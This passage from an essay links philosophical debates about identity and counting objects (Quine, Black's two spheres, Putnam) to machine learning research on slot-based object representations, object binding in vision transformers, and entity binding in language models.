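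Geach objected that Quine's procedure populates the world with income groups, job groups and groups of people with the same surname. He preferred to keep the people and say that two of them can be the same in one respect and different in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a richer theory need not include everything that its fragments posit. We can say that a theory of income alone is about income groups and still hold that a theory that also covers marriage, jobs and surnames is about people.

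The encyclopedia also gives a reason not to infer from such examples that identity itself depends on theories. To explain how the income theory merges Ann and Bob, we had to start by counting them as two people. The example shows only that a theory can miss a difference, not that the difference depends on the theory. Similarly, a researcher who reports that a network has merged two balls relies on a count of the balls that doesn't come from the network.

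### Two spheres exactly alike

Quine's rule resembles a much older principle, the identity of indiscernibles, according to which things that share all their properties are the same thing. This principle is the converse of Leibniz's law and is far more controversial. In *Quine on Identity*, Béziau accuses Quine of confusing identity in this sense with the trivial relation that each thing has to itself.

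Max Black gave the best-known argument against the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that things sharing all their properties are the same thing. He imagined a universe containing only two spheres, exactly alike. They have the same size and material, and each is the same distance from a sphere just like it. Because the space is symmetrical, no description of position picks out one sphere and not the other. The spheres share all their properties, yet there seem to be two. If such a universe is possible, the principle is false, and a model that merges whatever it can't describe differently will sometimes have too few objects.

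Simon Saunders, who was mainly interested in quantum particles, answered this with an idea about relations from Quine's later work. Each sphere is some distance from the other but not from itself, so this relation would not hold between them if they were one sphere.

Suppose Eve and Fay, who both earn £40,000, marry each other. Any description that fits Eve now fits Fay, since each earns £40,000 and is married to someone who earns £40,000. But if we merge them, the resulting object is married to itself, and the theory will contain the sentence "something is married to itself", which was false before. The merger changes the theory's content, so Quine's rule, carefully applied, forbids it, and the theory now has six objects.

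Critics reply that this is circular, because two spheres can be some distance apart only if there are already two of them. That is a good objection if the relation is meant to explain why there are two, but it has less force against Quine's rule, which requires only a sentence whose truth value would change if we merged the spheres. Ian Hacking made a more difficult reply in 1975. He argued that we can redescribe Black's universe as containing one sphere in a curved space, where someone who travels far enough in a straight line returns to the sphere they left. In that space a sphere can be some distance from itself. The number of spheres then depends on which geometry we choose, and we would have to weigh a preference for fewer spheres against a preference for simpler geometry.

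Relations help a model count things that are present together. Two red balls in view at once can be exactly alike, but representing one as left of the other justifies keeping two records. Relations help much less with the ball that goes behind the screen, because the earlier and later appearances are never in view together, and we would expect a time gap between them whether there is one ball or two.

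### The same evidence for different objects

In a later essay, "Ontological Relativity", Quine argued that evidence doesn't settle which objects a theory is about, even when we know which of its sentences are true. In his best-known example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might refer to rabbits, their attached parts, or their momentary stages. The linguist can't find out which by pointing, because whenever one is present, so are the others.

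Since one rabbit has many parts, the linguist could try to tell whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to their parts by pointing first to an ear and then to a foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The answer helps only if the linguist already knows which expression means "is the same as". If the expression in the question actually means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker who was talking about parts would also say yes. We can compensate for a different choice of objects by reinterpreting the words for sameness and number.

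Quine's more general argument uses what he called proxy functions, which pair each object with another, with no two objects sharing a partner. For instance, one proxy function pairs each thing with the rest of the universe. We can then reinterpret "the ball" to refer to the rest of the universe without the ball, and "is red" to apply to whatever is the rest of the universe without a red thing. "The ball is red" is true on the new interpretation exactly when it was true on the old one. If we reinterpret every other word in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value and its connection to what we observe.

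Proxy functions don't change the number of objects, although people sometimes cite this argument to show that the number is up to us. Two balls have two different partners, so a theory with two objects still has two after the switch. The rabbit example does allow different numbers, but only if the meanings of "same" and "two" change to compensate. Both challenge the claim that a record in a network must stand for the ball and not for something systematically paired with it, but neither gives a model a reason to merge objects or posit fewer. Quine answered that questions about reference make sense only relative to a background language, in which we take words such as "ball" at face value.

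### Three things or seven

Rudolf Carnap and Hilary Putnam made the more radical claim that how many things there are depends on the framework we use. In 1950, Carnap distinguished questions asked within a framework from questions about the framework itself. Within ordinary talk about bodies, we can ask whether there is a ball behind the screen and find out by looking. But he took the question of whether there are really any bodies at all to be a practical one, about whether to talk that way. On his view, we decide it by how useful, fruitful and simple the framework is, and it has no further true or false answer.

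Putnam illustrated this kind of view with a tiny world of three individuals, x₁, x₂ and x₃. A logician who counts only individuals finds three things. Another, who follows a Polish tradition in the theory of parts and wholes, holds that any things taken together make up a further thing. This logician counts the three individuals, the three pairs x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃, and the whole x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which makes seven things. In general, n individuals give 2ⁿ − 1 things, because each individual can be in or out of a combination and we leave out the empty combination. Putnam held that there is no further fact about whether the world really contains three things or seven.

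If he is right, the instruction "posit as few objects as possible" is incomplete until someone says what counts as an object. This is less of a problem if we only need to rank hypotheses. Two balls make more objects than one under either way of counting, so both logicians will agree on which hypothesis has fewer.

They won't agree about how much fewer, and that can change what a probabilistic model concludes. With Kemp and colleagues' prior, proportional to 1/n, five draws of five different balls made an urn of thirteen about four times as probable as an urn of five. Someone who counts every combination of balls as a thing will find 31 things in the urn of five and 8,191 in the urn of thirteen. A prior inversely proportional to that count has the same general form, but with it the same draws make the urn of five about 24 times as probable as the urn of thirteen.

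A natural and sensible reply is to count only the balls, because the combinations follow automatically once the balls exist. Schaffer's rule about fundamental entities gives much the same result. So does description length, since "any things together make up a further thing" is one short rule however many balls there are. But this reply gives up the raw number of things as the measure of simplicity, which is the measure that Putnam's example cast doubt on.

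Another response is that the two logicians differ only in words. When the second says "there are seven things", the first can translate this as "there are seven ways to choose one or more of the three individuals" and agree. If every sentence of one framework has a translation in the other with the same truth value, the logicians disagree only about how to use "thing". Putnam could accept much of this, but he denied that one use is correct and the other a manner of speaking. He compared his opponents' picture to dough that different people cut into different biscuits, and asked what the parts of the dough are before anyone cuts it. Any answer already sides with one of the logicians. Those who think that structure in the world fixes what objects there are will reply that some cuts follow real differences in how matter holds together, so the two frameworks need not be equally good even if they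 are translatable.

We can also use translation to tell which disputes about number are merely verbal. Putnam's frameworks translate in both directions. The income theory and the theory of people translate in only one, because we can restate everything about income groups in terms of people, but we can't work out from the three groups that Ann is married to Carl. No translation will reconcile a model with one ball behind the screen and a model with two, since they predict that we will see different things when someone lifts the screen.

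## Does limiting the number of objects improve a learned model?

An engineer who wants a network to distinguish one ball from two can either build in a small set of object variables or train a general-purpose network and accept whatever division of the scene proves useful. With built-in variables, the network can keep each ball's features together and apply the same rule of motion to all of them. But the engineer has to decide in advance how many variables to provide, and a general-purpose network may find a better division or do well without one. Some networks without built-in object variables also seem to learn which parts of an image belong together.

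This disagreement is easier to test than the philosophical ones, because researchers can change the number of object variables and see what the network learns.

### How Slot Attention divides an image

Most of these experiments use Slot Attention, a method that Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. An encoder network first turns the image into feature vectors, one for each patch. The method then creates K slots, each starting as a random vector from a bell curve whose centre and spread the network has learned. It repeats the following steps, often three times:

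1. Give each patch n and slot k a score s, which is higher when the patch's features match the slot's current contents better.
2. Turn each patch's scores into shares that add up to one, using the softmax function: A(n, k) = exp(s(n, k)) / Σⱼ exp(s(n, j)), where the sum runs over all K slots.
3. For each slot, average the features of all the patches, weighted by the slot's share of each patch.
4. Update the slot by combining this average with its previous contents, using a small learned network.

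A decoder then rebuilds the image from the slots, and training adjusts all the learned parts to make the rebuilt image more accurate, without labels showing where the objects are.

Because each patch's shares add up to one, a patch that goes mostly to one slot contributes little to the others. Suppose a patch of the red ball scores 2 with one slot and 0 with another. The first slot gets a share of 0.88 and the second gets 0.12. The first slot therefore becomes more like the ball, and the ball's patches match it better in the next round. If a third slot also scores 2, the shares are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and two slots now contain the same ball.

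K limits the number of objects because each slot holds at most one separate group of patches, and the background needs at least one slot. Within that limit, training doesn't favor fewer objects, because the error depends only on how well the slots together rebuild the image. The network isn't penalized for using two slots on one ball, and may rebuild the ball more accurately that way.

### What happens when the limit is wrong

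In *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023), Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues ran what they describe as the first systematic test of the choice of K. Their main dataset was CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images that each contain up to ten simple solids, so eleven slots are enough for the objects and the background. They tested 225 configurations, varying the number of slots during training and afterwards, and trained three networks for each.

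Oversegmentation splits one object into several, and undersegmentation merges several objects into one. To distinguish these errors, they compared pairs of pixels. Precision is the share of pairs grouped together by the network that belong to the same object, and recall is the share of pairs from the same object that the network groups together. Merging objects therefore lowers precision, and splitting them lowers recall.

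If an image contains four balls of 100 pixels each, it has 19,800 pairs of pixels from the same ball. A network that merges the balls two by two groups 39,800 pairs, including all the correct ones, so its precision is 0.50 and its recall is 1. A network that cuts every ball in half groups only 9,800 pairs, all of them correct, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.49. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is about 0.66 for both networks, although one found two objects and the other found eight. The field's usual score, the adjusted Rand index, is this harmonic mean after a correction for chance, so it can also be similar for networks that merge objects and networks that split them. Zimmermann and colleagues reported the index along with both measures, leaving out background pixels.

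When they trained networks with far too many slots, precision stayed high but recall fell, because the networks split objects, sometimes into recognisable parts such as the sides of a cube. With far too few slots, both measures fell. Some merging was inevitable, since there weren't enough slots for all the objects, but the networks also split objects and put parts of different ones into the same slot. Two other slot-based methods, one for video and one for three-dimensional scenes, behaved similarly on other datasets.

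Changing K after training did not correct these errors. If a network was trained with about eleven slots, giving it more later made little difference, while giving it fewer mostly made it merge objects. If it was trained with a badly chosen number, no later choice of K produced a good division. This is probably because K affects what the network learns to treat as one thing. A network that has learned to represent the sides of a cube separately doesn't learn that they belong together just because it later has fewer slots. A result from a video dataset supports this explanation, since a network trained with four slots did worse than networks trained with more, even on scenes with only three objects, for which four slots would have been enough.

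Lower training error doesn't reliably indicate a better division either. Across the configurations, the accuracy of the rebuilt image correlated at 0.88 with precision but only 0.45 with the adjusted Rand index. An engineer who picks the network that rebuilds images best may therefore pick one that splits objects. This training error resembles the description length of the data given the model, which leaves out the length added by describing extra objects in the model.

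The choice of K mattered much less when Zimmermann and colleagues trained networks on a different task, predicting how a scene would look from another camera position. Recall fell noticeably only at extreme values of K, such as 48 slots for scenes that needed five. They suggest that this is because the parts of an object never change viewpoint independently, so a network gains nothing by splitting them. This fits the view that structure in the world determines what the objects are, since the extra camera views contain more evidence about which parts belong together.

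Drawing boxes around the objects in the first frame of a video also reduced splitting, and training on boxes from the last frame as well reduced it further. The boxes specify which division people want. Zimmermann and colleagues say that without such guidance the task is "in principle ill-defined", because a tree can be one object for someone counting trees and hundreds for someone counting leaves.

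These results support limiting the number of objects, but not setting the limit as low as possible. The best limit was roughly the number needed for the scene with the most objects. A lower limit made the division into objects worse, even for scenes with few enough objects to fit within it.

### Letting the image set the number

A fixed number of slots can't suit both a nearly empty table and a crowded one, so several methods adjust the number to each image. AdaSlot (2024) learns which slots to keep. *MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes duplicates instead. It runs Slot Attention once and compares each slot with 512 prototypes (typical slot contents learned from the whole dataset). If several slots are closest to the same prototype, it keeps only one of them. It then starts a second round of Slot Attention from the prototypes matched to the remaining slots.

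MetaSlot can reunite the parts of a train that an ordinary network would split, but it carries the same risk as Quine's rule of merging whatever a theory can't distinguish. If the prototypes don't encode position, two identical red balls in different places could match the same prototype. MetaSlot would then treat one ball as a duplicate and keep a single slot for both.

Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, look for duplicates by location. Let pₙ and qₙ be the shares of patch n that go to two slots. Their overlap is

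overlap = Σₙ pₙqₙ / Σₙ (pₙ + qₙ − pₙqₙ).

If two slots divide every patch of a ball equally, each patch adds 0.25 to the numerator and 0.75 to the denominator, so the overlap is 1/3. This is the highest possible value, because two slots' shares of a patch can't add up to more than one. If one slot has the whole left half of the ball and the other has the right half, the overlap is zero.

The method finds the pair with the greatest overlap and merges it if the overlap exceeds a threshold, which the researchers estimate from the overlaps found in each dataset. The new slot is an average of the old ones, weighted by a and b, their total shares across all patches:

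new slot = (a × first slot + b × second slot) / (a + b).

If the first slot's shares add up to 30 patches and the second's to 10, the first contributes three quarters of the merged slot's contents. The method also adds the two slots' shares of each patch, then recalculates the overlaps and repeats until no pair exceeds the threshold. It can merge two slots that cover the same ball, but nothing in the formula makes it rejoin two halves that the slots have divided cleanly. It may also merge neighbouring objects of the same kind, because the pretrained image features it uses often distinguish kinds of objects better than individual ones.

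Chatzisavvas and colleagues judge the results by mean best overlap. For each real object, they take the predicted region that fits it best and divide the area the two share by the total area the two cover, then average the results over all objects. They added merging to DINOSAUR, a slot-based network that rebuilds the features of a pretrained network instead of the pixels. Its score rose from 44.0 to 47.8 on VOC, a set of photographs, and from 42.4 to 48.4 on MOVi-C, a set of synthetic scenes with realistic objects. With merging, the score of SPOT, a stronger slot-based network, rose only from 48.3 to 49.4 on VOC and fell slightly on COCO, another set of photographs.

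When they removed the surplus slots without combining their contents, the network scored 51.15 on VOC, almost the same as the original network's 51.2. Merging the slots instead raised the score to 55.3. (These scores are calculated by treating all objects of the same class as one region, so they are higher than those above.) Having fewer slots did not improve the score by itself. The improvement came from combining information about an object that had been spread over several slots, and from training the network with merging in place.

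Other evidence suggests that the number of slots isn't the main influence on these scores. Liu and colleagues report that AdaSlot gives no measurable gain over ordinary Slot Attention on real-world data. In figures that Chatzisavvas and colleagues collected from earlier papers, AdaSlot scores 35.6 on MOVi-C and MetaSlot 35.0, both below DINOSAUR with a fixed number of slots. A version of DINOSAUR that uses features from several layers of its encoder scores 49.2 on both VOC and MOVi-C, slightly more than the version with merging. The comparison shows that other changes can affect scores at least as much as adjusting the number of slots, but not that adjusting it does harm, because these networks differ in several ways.

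### A score that rewards merging

On MOVi-E, which has more crowded scenes than MOVi-C, merging doubled the adjusted Rand index for foreground pixels from 32 to 64. Chatzisavvas and colleagues consider this gain misleading and do not rely on the index, because it is known to favour dividing a scene into too few segments. Adding merging to SPOT raised its mean best overlap on the same dataset only from 40.1 to 41.4.

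The bias is clear when objects differ in size. In a scene with two balls of 1,000 pixels each and one of 50, a network that merges the small ball with a large one loses one of three objects, yet its adjusted Rand index is 0.95. A network that finds every ball but cuts a large one in half scores only 0.76. The number of pixel pairs in an object grows roughly with the square of its size, so splitting a large object separates more pairs that belong together than merging a small object into a large one wrongly joins.

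A researcher who used this score to decide whether networks should posit fewer objects would therefore be using a measure that already favours fewer. Mean best overlap has a different weakness. It ignores surplus regions in the background, so a network could posit several objects on an empty stretch of wall without losing points.

On MOVi-E, the method starts with 25 slots and performs about eight merges per image on average, leaving about 17. More slots remain for more crowded images. This is encouraging, but a roughly correct count doesn't guarantee that each slot contains the right object.

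### Adding objects when the data require them

Merging starts with too many slots and removes some. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a game-playing system of the same name, built at the company Verses, that starts small and adds components when it can't explain what it sees. AXIOM doesn't use neural networks. Its world model consists of four collections of components:

- objects, each with a position, colour, shape and speed;
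- types of object, based on colour and shape;
- patterns of motion, such as falling or bouncing, which any object can follow;
- patterns of interaction, which link an object's situation and the player's action to a reward and to the object's next motion.

All four can grow by the same rule. For each new observation, AXIOM finds the existing component that predicts it best. It adds a new component if

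ℓ < log p₀ + log α,

where ℓ is the expected log-probability of the observation under that best component, p₀ is its probability under an empty component and α sets how readily the collection grows. If α is 0.1, AXIOM keeps using an existing object for a pixel unless that object makes the pixel more than ten times less probable than an empty one would. A small α works like a prior preference for fewer objects, which enough evidence can overcome. Each collection also has a fixed maximum size.

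Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries merging pairs of interaction patterns and keeps a merger only if it improves a score based on the model's predictions of reward and motion. For example, if it has lost points when a ball hit the bottom of the screen in several places, it can combine these events into one pattern that also covers the places in between. Merging does not reduce the number of objects. Ten identical falling balls can share one type and one pattern of motion, but AXIOM still represents them as ten objects. Much of its economy is therefore closer to Lewis's preference for fewer kinds, or to a short description with reusable rules, than to a preference for fewer objects.

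The developers tested AXIOM on ten simple games of their own, with 10,000 steps of play per game and ten runs of each. They compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two neural-network systems that learn games from pixels without built-in objects. The table gives the average total reward in six of the games, including AXIOM's reward with merging switched off.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging |
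|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 |

AXIOM had the highest average reward of the three systems in six of the ten games and tied for the highest in two. In the other two, Drive and Cross, its average was lower than both rivals', although *AXIOM* claims that the system's rewards were higher or on par in every game. Merging patterns was essential in Gold and Hunt, where the system has to generalise across the screen, but it did harm in Cross. The developers say this is because merging early made AXIOM explore less.

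These results are good evidence that a system with built-in objects can learn some simple games quickly. They are weaker evidence that the objects are the reason, because AXIOM also differs from the systems it was compared with in how it learns, plans and explores. The screen is also easy to divide into objects in these games, since every object is a shape in a single colour. None of the reported variants changes how readily AXIOM adds objects, so we can't tell from these results whether it would play better with fewer.

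The developers also changed the objects' appearance halfway through a game. AXIOM coped well with new shapes, but when the colours changed, it added new types, because its types depend on colour as well as shape. It then had to relearn how the objects moved, even though their movement had not changed. Its score dipped and then recovered.

### Whether built-in objects are worth having

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have put too much effort into getting slots to discover objects. Segmentation models, which learn to outline things in images from large collections of example outlines, already do this much better. On the MOVi-C dataset, the best slot-based network in the paper's comparison had a mean best overlap of 44.2, against 65.4 and 73.5 for the segmentation models HQES and Segment Anything. On MOVi-E, the scores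 were 29.9, 63.8 and 69.7. Neither segmentation model had been trained on these datasets, and both can handle a variable number of objects.

The comparison is somewhat unfair as a test of learning, because slot-based networks have to find objects without example outlines, but it is fair for an engineer who just needs the objects. It also suggests that examples of what people count as objects guide a model to the right division far better than a limit on slots does. That supports the view that the right division depends partly on what someone wants to pick out, although the example outlines may themselves follow real boundaries between things.

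Researchers have long promised that networks with separate object representations would learn from fewer examples, cope better with unfamiliar scenes and identify causes. Rubinstein and colleagues' more serious criticism is that most studies measure only how well a network outlines objects, rather than testing for these benefits. They acknowledge useful work on games, reasoning and planning, but report "a consistent lack of empirical evidence" that such networks need fewer examples or help to identify causal mechanisms.

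AXIOM's results partly answer them on learning speed. In their 2026 work on slot merging, Chatzisavvas and colleagues also tested how useful the slots were for later tasks. They kept their trained networks fixed and trained small additional networks to identify objects from the slots. Merging raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.0% on one recognition task and from 74.3% to 77.0% on another, which also required predicting where each object was. When the slots were used with an image generator, merging made newly composed scenes more realistic and let a user remove a whole object without leaving fragments behind. These tests all compare merged slots with unmerged ones. They therefore support giving each object a single slot in networks that use slots, but they don't show that slots are better than a general-purpose representation.

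Rubinstein and colleagues' own test does include a network without slots, HQES. They had CLIP, a widely used network that matches images with text, classify objects cut out from their backgrounds. Backgrounds can mislead a classifier, for example when a land bird appears over water. On a set of bird images designed to test this, CLIP's accuracy on its worst group of images was 83.6% with the whole picture, 92.1% with cut-outs from a slot-based network and 96.0% with cut-outs from HQES.

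However, these higher figures depend on information that a real system wouldn't have. For each image, the researchers used the correct label to choose which cut-out to classify, to separate the quality of the cut-outs from the difficulty of choosing among them. When they instead based the choice on the confidence of a group of classifiers, the figures fell to 83.8% and 86.8%. On another test with misleading backgrounds, CLIP's accuracy was 91.9% with the whole picture but 88.6% with HQES cut-outs chosen this way. Using the label to choose among the HQES cut-outs raised CLIP's accuracy to 95.2%, so most of the remaining difficulty lay in working out which objects mattered.

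## Do trained networks represent individual objects or only similar features?

A vision transformer without slots may still group the patches of an image, but perhaps only because the parts of one object usually look alike. Testing this requires cases where looks mislead, such as two red balls from the same mould, or a mug whose plain handle looks nothing like its painted side. A network that compares only features will treat the two balls as one thing and break up the mug, while one that represents individual objects will keep the balls apart and the mug together. To show that the network uses this distinction, a test must also find that it affects the output, because a probe can read information that the network never uses, as Huang and Chang found in their counting experiment.

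### A probe for pairs of patches

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested several trained vision transformers on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Each photograph had 1,369 patches. The researchers left the transformers unchanged and trained a probe on pairs of patches. From the two patches' vectors at a given layer, x and y, it estimates the probability that both patches belong to the same object:

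P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b).

The probe multiplies each number in x by each number in y, weights the products with a learned matrix W, and adds them and a constant b. The function σ turns the total into a probability. The probe uses products because whether two patches belong to the same object depends on both patches together. Suppose a network marks every patch of one car with +1 and every patch of another with −1. If a probe adds the marks, two patches of the same car give 2 or −2 and patches of different cars give 0, so no single cut-off separates "same" from "different". Multiplying the marks gives 1 for two patches of the same car and −1 for patches of different cars. Transformers compute similar products when they pass information between patches, so they could use a distinction stored in this form.

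As expected, a probe that only added did much worse. Li and colleagues also tried a probe that first estimates the class of each patch and then compares the estimates. If both patches are 90% likely to be car and 10% likely to be boat, its score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, whether the picture contains one car or two. The pairwise probe did better, which suggests that the vectors contain more than the class. It also did better than a probe that first assigned each patch to a particular object and then compared the assignments. Li and colleagues attribute this to information being lost when each patch is forced into a category.

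How well the pairwise probe worked depended on how the transformer had been trained.

| Network | What it learned to do | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give matching outputs for different views of one image | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | Name the main object in a photograph | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

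Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. A stronger baseline, which answers "same" whenever the distance between the two patches' vectors is below a learned threshold, scored 77.2%. DINOv2-Large scored 13 points above that baseline, while MAE scored below it.

MAE's result bears on the claim by Hildebrandt and colleagues that prediction doesn't require objects. MAE learned by predicting the missing parts of pictures, yet its vectors contain little that this probe can use to tell which parts belong together. A more complex probe might find more. The successes also call for caution, because the probe learned from outlines drawn by people. Its accuracy shows that it can recover people's division of the scene from the vectors, but other divisions may be recoverable too.

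### Identical cars

To test the harder case, Li and colleagues made a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as the red parts of the cars and the boat. In the middle layers, it mostly kept each vehicle separate, including the identical cars. Towards the last layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together.

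The transformer could have distinguished the identical cars only by their positions. Li and colleagues prove that if two patches look the same and come with the same position signal, the transformer must compute the same result for both. Unlike Black's two spheres, the cars stand in a fixed frame, so one can be identified as the car on the left. The researchers also found that a patch's position became harder to read from the vectors in the late layers, where the representations of the two cars merged.

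The middle layers could be representing two cars or just two places. In a further test with four identical cars, Li and colleagues subtracted the vector of each patch of one car from the vector of the matching patch of another. The differences formed a separate, tight cluster for each pair of cars, which they took as evidence that the cars are represented as distinct objects. But the same clusters could appear if the vectors only recorded position. Within a pair, every patch of one car is the same distance and direction from its match in the other, so if the vectors encode position linearly, the differences will be alike even if nothing marks the patches as parts of a car.

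A photograph of overlapping deer is better evidence that the network records more than location. The probe told the deer apart and matched separated regions of the same deer. A rule that grouped nearby patches would tend to fail at both, but this is only one picture.

### Disturbing the signal

Li and colleagues intervened on layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, where the probe had worked best. They took the component of each patch's vector that the probe reads and shuffled these components among the patches. They then trained new output layers to outline things in the image, and measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions. The overlap fell from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects, and from 44.1% to 39.2% for classes, where all the cars in a picture count as one region. The network's error on its original training task rose by about 9%.

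They also tried to strengthen the signal by using the correct object outlines to replace each patch's component with the average over its object. This raised the overlap for individual objects to 37.0%, while the overlap for classes fell slightly, to 43.6%. In both experiments, the overlap changed more for individual objects than for classes, as one would expect if the component carries information about individuals.

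The shuffling experiment would be stronger if the researchers had also shuffled another component of the same size as a control, since scrambling almost any part of the vectors could do some damage. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal relationship between binding and performance on later tasks. They also found that the transformer passed somewhat more information between patches that the probe classified as parts of the same object, but the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.20.

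### Nearness and class

Two patches picked at random from one object are usually close together, so a probe can be accurate overall while rarely linking the far ends of anything. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by an independent researcher, measured how the same kind of probe depends on distance in DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. For two patches of the same object, d patches apart, the average probability that the probe assigned to "same object" was close to

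P = a·exp(−d/λ) + c.

The first term shrinks with distance at a rate set by λ, and the probability levels off at c. On the COCO photographs, the probability for DINOv3 fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. The fitted λ was about 5.5, so the first term halves roughly every four patches, and c was about 0.43. The numbers depend on the probe and on how one groups the distances, but Singal found a decline with three types of probe.

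The probe therefore did worst on large objects. It correctly linked 97.5% of patch pairs within objects that covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% within objects that covered 64 or more. Object size made little difference when Singal compared pairs at the same distance, so large objects were harder mainly because more of their patches were far apart.

Singal treats c as residual binding that doesn't depend on distance. But a probe trained on equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs would output 0.5 if it had no information, so a level of 0.43 alone is not evidence that the network links distant patches. Whether it is evidence depends on how much lower the probe's outputs are for patches from different objects at the same distance.

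The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to separate patches of two objects of the same class, such as two cars, than patches of two objects of different classes, such as a car and a boat. Neither the distance between the patches nor the size of the objects explained this deficit. A simple rule based on the similarity of the two vectors had a deficit of only 5 to 6 points. Singal concludes that the probe uses information beyond raw similarity, which seems right, but this extra information makes it more sensitive to class than to individual identity. The similarity rule's smaller deficit doesn't mean that it is better at telling two cars apart, because it is less accurate overall and so has less accuracy to lose.

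Other findings give more support to the view that networks represent individual objects. The probe linked a part, such as a handle, with the rest of its mug as often as it linked two patches of the whole mug. Partly hiding an object made almost no difference once Singal controlled for the object's size. The handle result is roughly what the mug test requires, though the handle's closeness to the mug could also explain it.

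The evidence rules out grouping by class alone, since a network that did only that could never separate two cars, but it doesn't rule out grouping by class and nearness together. Ruling that out would require comparing pairs of patches that are the same distance apart and show the same class of thing, where some pairs lie on one object and others on two. Singal's matched comparison instead compares two objects of one class with two objects of different classes. For now, "weak individuation" seems a fair description of the middle layers. They often separate things that share a class, but they rely heavily on position to do so, and they only loosely connect the distant parts of a large object.

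The studies also differ on where in the network this happens. In Li's picture, the identical cars merged in the last layers of DINOv2. In Singal's photographs, the same-class deficit in DINOv2 was largest halfway through, at 13.5 points, and smallest at the end, at 4.0. It is too early to say which pattern is typical, because Li used artificial scenes with exact copies, and Singal measured only four layers and calls that part of the work exploratory.

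### Tags for people in a text

The same problem arises for a language model when a text describes two people. If Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, the model has to answer "Bangkok" rather than "Paris" when someone asks where Bob lives. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that language models solve this with binding IDs, which are vectors that act as tags. On this account, the model adds one tag to its representations of both "Alice" and "France" and another to its representations of both "Bob" and "Thailand". It then answers the question by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's.

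They tested this on LLaMA-30B, an early open language model, by swapping the tags. They averaged the activations for the country mentioned second over many texts and subtracted the average for the country mentioned first. This cancels out what is specific to each country and leaves the difference between the tags. They then added this difference to the activations for France and subtracted it from those for Thailand. France should now carry Bob's tag, so the model should answer that Bob lives in Paris.

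The model answered 99% to 100% of questions correctly before the swap and 0% to 3% after it, as expected if the model now paired each person with the wrong country. Swapping the names' tags instead had the same effect. When the researchers swapped both the names' and the countries' tags, the two swaps cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random vectors in place of the tag differences had almost no effect.

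This intervention is more informative than most of the evidence from images, because it changes which person a fact belongs to without changing the person or the fact. The tags also don't describe anyone, since the same tag works for Alice in one text and for somebody else in another, much as an object file can stay with a thing whose description changes.

A record of a person holds more than a tag that joins one name to one fact. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied longer texts in which each person has several facts. For example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. In two models with about eight billion parameters each, Llama 3 and Qwen3, they found that the representations of the cities form a rough grid. One direction follows the order in which the people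 appear and the other follows the order of the relations, so Berlin belongs in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

When the researchers moved a city's representation across this grid, the model's preference for that city as the answer was strongest in the matching cell and weakened outside it. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions lowered accuracy, but disturbing them along random directions had little effect. Jose's birthplace and home share a coordinate, so this arrangement is closer to a list of objects with several properties each.

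### Position, content and pointers

The grid identifies people by their order in the text, which becomes unreliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, devised an experiment that separates three ways a model might find an answer. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers ran the model on the second text, copied its activations just before it retrieved the answer, and inserted them at the same point in its run on the original text.

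If those activations mean "the item in second place", the model should now answer "jam", because Joe and his jam come second in the original. If they mean "whatever goes with Ann", it should answer "ale". If they are a pointer to the word "pie", it should answer "pie". If the copied activations have no effect, it should still answer "tea".

With 20 people in the list, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and many of its other answers were items close to the indicated place. Content and pointers, which pick out a single item, partly made up for this imprecision. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters used similar mixtures of these three methods. A formula that combined all three predicted Gemma 2 2B's answers with an average similarity of 0.95 out of 1.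 A formula that used only exact position scored 0.44, lower than one that gave every item the same chance.

The copied activations could have contained the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which didn't appear in the original. Copying the activations then did not make the model answer "cod", but copying those from one layer later did. At the earlier layer, the activations apparently held only a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original text, and by the next layer the model had retrieved the word.

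As in Singal's results with images, information about position is imprecise, and items near each other are the easiest to confuse. When the researchers put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler between the people, position became almost useless for most of the first half of the list, and retrieval by content also weakened.

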